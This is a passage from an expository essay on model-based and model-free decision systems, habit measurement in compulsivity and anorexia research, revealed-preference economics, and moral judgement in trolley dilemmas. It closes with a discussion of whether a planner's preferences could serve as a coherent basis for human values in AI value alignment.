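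On days when people intended to drink less, estimated intake was 2.5 grams of alcohol for someone with the highest w in the group and 8.4 grams for someone with the lowest. A small bottle of beer contains about 13 grams. Both estimates are far below the group's average of 32 grams a day, partly because the analysis used logarithms, which reduce the influence of heavy drinking days. The difference of 5.9 grams is uncertain, with a standard error of 3.4 grams.

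People who planned more (a higher w) were no more likely to intend to drink less, and without that intention they drank about as much as others. People with severe alcohol use disorder planned as much as those with a mild form. Most earlier studies also found no difference in planning between people with and without the disorder, although one found that young men who planned less increased their drinking during binges faster over three years.

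The two daily-life studies are hard to compare. An intention for the next eight days leaves time to arrange an evening without alcohol, while a sudden desire may leave little time to plan. This difference in timing could explain why w mattered in one study and not the other, but so could the different participants, or chance in a group of 67.

### Anorexia as a habit

Habit seems a natural explanation for anorexia nervosa. Someone starts dieting to lose weight, and the weight loss or other people's approval rewards them. Later they keep restricting their food, often through rigid routines, even when they know it is harming them and want to recover. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* (Foerde, 2025) reviews the evidence, which depends heavily on how researchers measure habit.

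Questionnaires give the strongest support. Patients describe their food restriction as habitual, and those who have been ill for longer report stronger habits. But when one study asked patients about their habits during daily life, they reported more habits than healthy people did, with both food and hygiene, but did not rate them as stronger.

Most outcome devaluation experiments have found no difference between patients and healthy people. Feeding patients until they are full would be unsuitable, so researchers have used points and unpleasant noises instead. In one set of experiments, patients did as well as healthy people on two versions of the slips-of-action task and on a task in which they avoided a noise. Two later studies also used the slips-of-action task. One found more habitual responding in patients who mainly restrict their food, while the other found no difference in patients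 who also binge or purge.

In the two-step task, Foerde and colleagues had earlier found weaker planning in patients but normal model-free control, whether they were working for money or food. Their planning was still weaker after treatment had restored their weight. A second study, of adolescents, found weaker planning mainly in those who restrict their food, and mainly when they were trying to avoid losses. Their model-free control was weaker than normal for losses but stronger for gains. The first study had instead found the larger effect in patients who binge or purge.

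Foerde concludes that the two-step studies point toward more habitual control. The studies show a shift in the balance between model-based and model-free control, but the first found no increase in the model-free part, so a patient who plans less than other people does not necessarily have stronger habits.

### Whether habit tasks agree

This mixed evidence may mean that the tasks measure different things. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* compared six tasks in about 210 young adults, mostly students. Two used outcome devaluation, one made the action pointless and one was a version of the two-step task. In the two new tasks, the researchers varied how often people chose each option and later checked whether they still favoured the ones they had chosen more often.

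If all six measure a person's tendency to form habits, someone who scores high on one should usually score high on the others. The researchers had expected correlations of at least 0.5, but the largest absolute correlation was 0.09 for choices and 0.20 for response times. The four older tasks had produced their usual average results, so unusual participants don't explain the weak correlations.

None of the tasks matched what people said about their habits in daily life either. The largest correlation between choices and a habit questionnaire was 0.24, in the opposite direction from the one expected. Some questionnaire scores correlated more strongly with anxiety (up to 0.59) and chronic stress (up to 0.60), so patients with anorexia who report strong habits may partly be reporting distress.

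The two-step weight, w, was more closely related to working memory than to compulsivity. People with better working memory planned more (r = 0.41, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63). Working memory would therefore account for about 17% of the variation in w, whereas compulsivity explained 1.4% of the remaining variation in the pooled data. In 2016, Gillan and colleagues controlled for IQ but not for working memory, which they mention as a possible contributor to their result.

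Age differences are similarly hard to interpret. In *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence*, Petrie, Parr and colleagues (2025) tested 217 people aged 10 to 32, some more than once. Signs of planning, signs of model-free control and the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its result all increased with age, and the correlations between these three measures ranged from 0.60 to 0.71. Part of the increase may be due to older participants choosing less randomly, which would make every pattern in their choices clearer.

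Petrie and colleagues treat repetition as a measure of habit, but a person may also repeat a choice on purpose. Among adults, planning seems to decline again with age. In both samples from 2016, older people planned less than younger ones but had fewer psychiatric symptoms on all nine questionnaires. The cause of this decline is therefore probably not what links weak planning to compulsivity.

### How stable a person's score is

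People's scores on the two-step task, like those on the go/no-go task, have not been reliably stable. Stability is usually measured by test-retest reliability, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to the others and 0 if the first score doesn't predict the second. For planning in the two-step task, Donegan and colleagues cite one set of estimates from 0.14 to 0.40. Another set ranged from −0.10 to 0.91, with a median of 0.45, depending only on how the researchers analysed the data.

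Poor reliability makes real relationships look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the reliability is 0.45 for planning and 0.71 for symptoms, the second being the figure Gillan and colleagues give for self-reported OCD. The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is about 0.57, so a true correlation of −0.21 would be measured as −0.12. The true link between compulsivity and planning may therefore be nearly twice as strong as the measured one, but it would still be modest.

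The six habit tasks could have the same problem, since the study did not measure their reliability. But for a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.09, two equally reliable tasks would each need a reliability of 0.18, which is very low.

Shahar and colleagues tried to improve the two-step estimates, using data from 554 people aged 14 to 24 who had done the task twice, about a year and a half apart. Estimates of w based on choices alone were not very stable, but they became much more stable when the researchers also used response times and more trials. Response times add information about how clear a person's preference was.

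*No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, a 2019 study in which people practised the task repeatedly, reports a much higher reliability of 0.95. It also reports that the standard deviation of the scores was larger than their average, and advises caution because the practice was meant to change people's behaviour.

A more reliable measure doesn't guarantee a closer link with symptoms. Donegan and colleagues turned the task into a phone game in which players chose between two containers of coloured balls to fire at diamonds, and analysed data from 5,005 people. Using more trials hardly changed the link between planning and compulsivity, because the early trials provided most of the information. Later in the game, people may have relied on routines they had already worked out.

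### Weak planning, strong habits and their causes

According to the theory of compulsion, compulsive people plan less and habits control more of their behaviour. The link between compulsivity and weaker planning is small but has held up in several large samples. The evidence for stronger habits is much poorer. In the 2016 study, model-free control was not related to scores on any of the questionnaires.

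That result doesn't show that compulsive people have habits of ordinary strength, because the model-free score may not measure habits. Petrie and colleagues note that most studies have found no link between this score and performance on devaluation tests. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, suggests that weak planning may allow people to rely more on habit. On this view, someone with habits of ordinary strength could still behave compulsively because their planning is too weak to override those habits. This is plausible, but a correlation between symptoms and planning can't confirm it.

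Compulsions might also weaken planning, for example by occupying a person's attention during the task. Fox and colleagues cite evidence against this. Planning did not improve after successful treatment, and the patients with anorexia still planned less after regaining weight. Weak planning may therefore be a lasting trait that makes some people more vulnerable to compulsions. But years of illness could also weaken planning in a way that persists after the symptoms improve.

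A third possibility is that something else causes both, such as poor working memory or difficulty understanding the task. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found that people with OCD planned more once someone had explained the task. Donegan and colleagues think that good instructions may also reduce the difference between these patients and healthy people, although the study had only 46 patients with OCD. Difficulty remembering the transitions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because more compulsive players still planned less in the phone game, where the containers showed how many balls of each colour they held.

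The most direct test would be to improve people's planning and see whether their compulsions weaken. Practising the two-step task is unlikely to be enough, since it did not change the balance between planning and model-free control in the 2019 training study. Higher rewards make people plan more, but it is impractical to pay patients for every decision they make in daily life.

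## Which system's values count as the person's own

A man who washes his hands until they bleed and says he wants to stop has told us which of his tendencies to side with. Usually nobody has asked the person, and economists have traditionally inferred what people value from what they choose. If a woman takes an apple when she could have had chocolate, they conclude that she values the apple more. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe this method, called revealed preference, as resting on an assumption of "100 percent rationality".

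That conclusion doesn't follow if her choice mixes several valuations. A participant in the two-step task may pick B when rested and A when tired, only because w has fallen. Her choices would then seem to show that she prefers each option to the other. This case is fairly easy to resolve, because she wants coins and a correct plan is the better guide to them on that trial. It is harder to say what someone values when the systems seem to favour different ends.

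### When a choice is a mistake

Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, gave an economic theory of choices that go against a person's own preferences. In their model, a drug user starts each period in a "cold" mode, in which she considers every option, foresees the consequences, and decides whether to go out, stay at home or enter a clinic. Cues she then meets may put her into a "hot" mode, in which she always takes the drug if she can get it. Past use makes this switch more likely. Her preferences are the same in both modes, but in the hot mode she no longer attends to all her options or their consequences.

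Suppose a party is worth 5 more to her than an evening at home, and taking the drug leaves her 20 worse off overall, even after counting the high. The chance of entering the hot mode is 50% at the party and 10% at home. The party is worth 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 and staying at home is worth −0.1 × 20 = −2, so she stays home. If she does go out and takes the drug, that counts as a mistake in the model.

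The hot mode differs from model-free control and looks more like an automatic response to a cue, but it raises the same question of why one kind of choice should count for less than another. Bernheim and Rangel point out that addicts sometimes call their drug use a mistake even as they use. In 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely, but only 4.7% managed to stop for more than three months. Some drinkers take disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant, and some drug users enter clinics where they expect to crave the drug but can't get it. If a craving were simply a change of taste, these users should prefer a clinic that supplied the drug on request. A later version of the theory, *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), also assumes that addicts understand their weakness and manage it.

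Taking disulfiram is good evidence of conflict, but it doesn't fully settle which side is right. A person decides to take it when the drink is still some way off, so the decision shows what she wants from a distance. The dispute is about whether distant choices deserve more weight than immediate ones.

Bernheim later warned that economists can argue in a circle when they call a choice a mistake because it conflicts with the person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the remaining choices. He proposes a narrower test, under which economists should set a choice aside only if the person misunderstood what the options would lead to. In his example, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She could have a red box of apples, but she picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears. Economists can set her choice aside because she was wrong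 about what was in the box, without questioning which fruits she prefers.

The man who walks to the closed café is in Norma's position. He goes out for coffee he can't get because of a cached value, and correcting that value wouldn't override anything he cares about. Addiction is less clear. Some addicts report that they knew it would be a disaster as they went to find the drug, so they had the information, but it didn't guide what they did.

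Even a perfect description of how someone chooses might not reveal what she values. Bernheim imagines a person who takes the option that scores highest on one quantity, provided it scores high enough on another. The first could be how noticeable an option is and the second how much she would enjoy it, or the other way round, or she might care about both. Her choices would be the same in each case. The weighted mixture used in the two-step task has the same problem. A researcher who knew the weight w exactly still couldn't tell from the equation whether the model-based part is the person's real valuation and the model-free part a distortion.

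Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, avoid picking one reading. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone's price for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on how the question is put, they conclude only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. This method never overrules a choice, but it cannot rank A and B for the participant who picks B when rested and A when tired, unless there is separate evidence that tiredness makes her misunderstand the task. Ordinary randomness in her choices would be enough to prevent a ranking.

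Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the search for the preferences behind people's mistakes. They argue that it assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without an account of how that agent thinks. In one experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but that doesn't make either valuation correct. By contrast, a cheaper tariff for the same electricity is better whatever the customer thinks.

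*The econ within or the econ above* defends the search without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This can explain what is wrong with having two prices for one mug, but it can't by itself establish which price should change.

### A hidden set of preferences

In 2012, a writer on AI safety suggested that the division between systems might make human values easier to find. People's choices violate the axioms of expected utility theory, so no single utility function (a consistent scale of how good each outcome is) describes them. The writer drew on a 2011 chapter by Dayan to propose that these violations may occur because model-based, model-free and Pavlovian systems all contribute values to each choice. The model-based system might have something like a coherent utility function, which the other two obscure.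 On reflection, people might reject the other two systems' values as shortcuts that evolved because they need little computation, and accept only the model-based system's preferences as their own.

This would help with coherent extrapolated volition, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, as far as their wishes agree. The AI's designers could start from one consistent set of preferences instead of a conflicting mixture. The argument was openly tentative, since nobody knew whether the model-based system has coherent preferences. Most of the experiments described so far can't test this, because they reward people with money or points, which already puts the outcomes on a single scale of value.

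Yudkowsky thought keeping only the planner's preferences was a suspiciously convenient answer. Someone who did so might later discover that love and friendship had been in the other two systems. A father who gets up for a crying baby may be responding automatically to the cry, and that response could be part of his love for the child.

Another reply was that natural selection could act only on the behaviour the systems produced together, so there is no reason to trust any one of them alone. For example, if automatic fear has always kept people back from cliff edges, their planning system could have evolved to give the danger too little weight without doing much harm. Without the fear, the planning system's preferences would be reckless.

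Probably no one could separate the planner from the rest, either. Plans often include a step that worked last time, even if the person doesn't know why. Cushman (2013) describes how model-free learning may help choose the parts of a plan. Someone making a sandwich might set the goal of getting cheese because setting that goal has worked before, and only then work out how to get it. If people also plan a few steps ahead and use values cached from past experience for later steps, as Keramati and colleagues suggested, the planner's preferences already include those cached values.

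An even more basic difficulty is that the planning equation includes a reward term for how good each immediate result is, but searching the map doesn't supply it. A planner with a perfect map of the town can work out how to reach the café, but not whether coffee is worth having. That has to come from taste, thirst, affection or some other source, and the planner's preferences can only be as consistent as those sources are.

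Infante and colleagues cite a study in which workers picked a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Someone who relied entirely on planning would do the same if a chocolate bar seemed more rewarding to her whenever she was hungry. Her choices would be inconsistent even though a single system produced them all.

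Treating whatever the brain finds rewarding as the person's real ends wouldn't solve this. Heroin would probably be very rewarding to most people who have never tried it, yet they don't want it, and few would accept that they secretly value it.

### Refusing to push one person to save five

Moral judgement is a useful test case because the systems seem to disagree about ends as well as means. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people approve of flipping a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Only a small minority approve of pushing someone into its path to stop it, although this also kills one person and saves five.

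Cushman attributes the difference to cached values. A planner who counts every life equally favours saving the five in both cases. But a model-free learner gives pushing people a negative value because it has usually led to distress or punishment, while flipping a switch has no such history. People may also learn these values by watching others or hearing warnings, which would explain why they recoil from violent acts they have never committed.

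Some of the evidence comes from pretend attacks that hurt nobody, such as shooting an experimenter with a replica gun or hitting a fake leg with a hammer. Volunteers' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more when they performed these acts than when they watched them or made similar nonviolent movements. In other studies, people who said they would be upset by acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person for several, even when the two sets of questions were asked two years apart. How upset they said they would be by seeing someone injured predicted these judgements weakly or not at all. Greene and Young (2020) likewise treat general systems for valuing actions and outcomes as central to moral thinking, and note that none of the brain systems involved seems to be specifically moral.

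Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds that a Pavlovian response to the expected screams and gore may make people hold back, on top of any cached aversion to pushing. Huys and colleagues found that people prune a decision tree where they encounter a large loss. Crockett uses this finding to explain why people object more to flipping a switch that drops a man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path than to flipping one that diverts the trolley onto a track where he is standing.

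Suppose each life counts as 1, and people give half weight to a death and everything that depends on it. With the side track, the five survive whether or not the man is there, so flipping the switch is worth 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the rescue depends on his death, so using it is worth 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. Without pruning, everything would get full weight and both actions would be worth 4. Cushman offers a different explanation. Using the trapdoor requires adopting "harm a person" as an intermediate goal, which has usually turned out badly, while diverting a trolley doesn't require that goal.

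Both accounts mostly explain judgements that researchers already knew about. Cushman made one new prediction but left it for later research: pushing someone with your hands should seem worse than pushing them with your buttocks, because it is a more typical way to hurt people. Crockett also cited evidence that stress makes people less willing to sacrifice one person for five and shifts them toward model-free control, though the evidence for that shift has since weakened.

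Even if the refusal to push comes from a cached value, it may not be a mistake like the trip to the closed café. One could dismiss both as lessons from the past that no longer apply, much as the volunteers with the replica gun felt an aversion and pulled the trigger anyway. But the man at the café only wanted coffee, so he was wrong to go once it had closed. Someone who refuses to push may know exactly what will happen and still care about not killing a person with her own hands. Bernheim would call this a direct judgement, one about what matters for its own sake, and no further fact about the trolley would correct it.

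Planning does not guarantee the opposite answer either. Cushman notes that rewards can attach to actions as well as outcomes, and that a model-based system could place no value on other people's lives or value reputation more. A planner who gave killing a large enough penalty would refuse to push. Concern for the five workers is also learned, probably in part from upbringing and sympathy, so rejecting every learned value would mean rejecting that concern too.

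The aversion may be useful. In a real emergency, nobody could be sure that a body would stop a trolley, and Crockett suggests that moral rules help people avoid trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Planning may also retrain cached values, as in Dyna, so the aversion could partly reflect earlier thought.

A better reason to doubt the judgement would be that it depends on something the person considers irrelevant. Suppose she approves of dropping the man through the trapdoor but not of pushing him, and decides on reflection that touching him makes no moral difference. She then has reason to change one of her judgements, but as with the two prices for the mug, she can't work out which one from the inconsistency alone.

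### If people have few cached values

Much behaviour that looks model-free may come from repetition or from planning with mistaken beliefs. If habits come from repetition alone, they contain no values that compete with the planner's, and a person could drop them without losing any of her preferences. Yudkowsky's worry would then apply mainly to Pavlovian responses. If people are instead planning with mistaken beliefs, nobody has to decide which system represents them. Like Norma with the yellow box, they have a false belief, and the remedy is to correct it, as clearer instructions did in the two-step task.

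Cushman's account of moral judgement would be weakened most, because it depends on a stored negative value for acts like pushing. Crockett's account would keep its Pavlovian part. The pretend attacks still suggest that people are averse to performing such acts, since an automatic response to the sight of them should also have appeared in people who only watched. But that aversion could come from a learned rule against hurting people, without any running estimate of past punishments.

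Even without cached values, the planner's preferences might not be coherent. Bernheim doubts that people have complete preferences stored in their heads. He thinks they more likely weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose, with weights that depend on what the situation brings to mind. If so, someone who always planned could weigh the same options differently from one day to the next, and there would be no hidden utility function for an AI to find.
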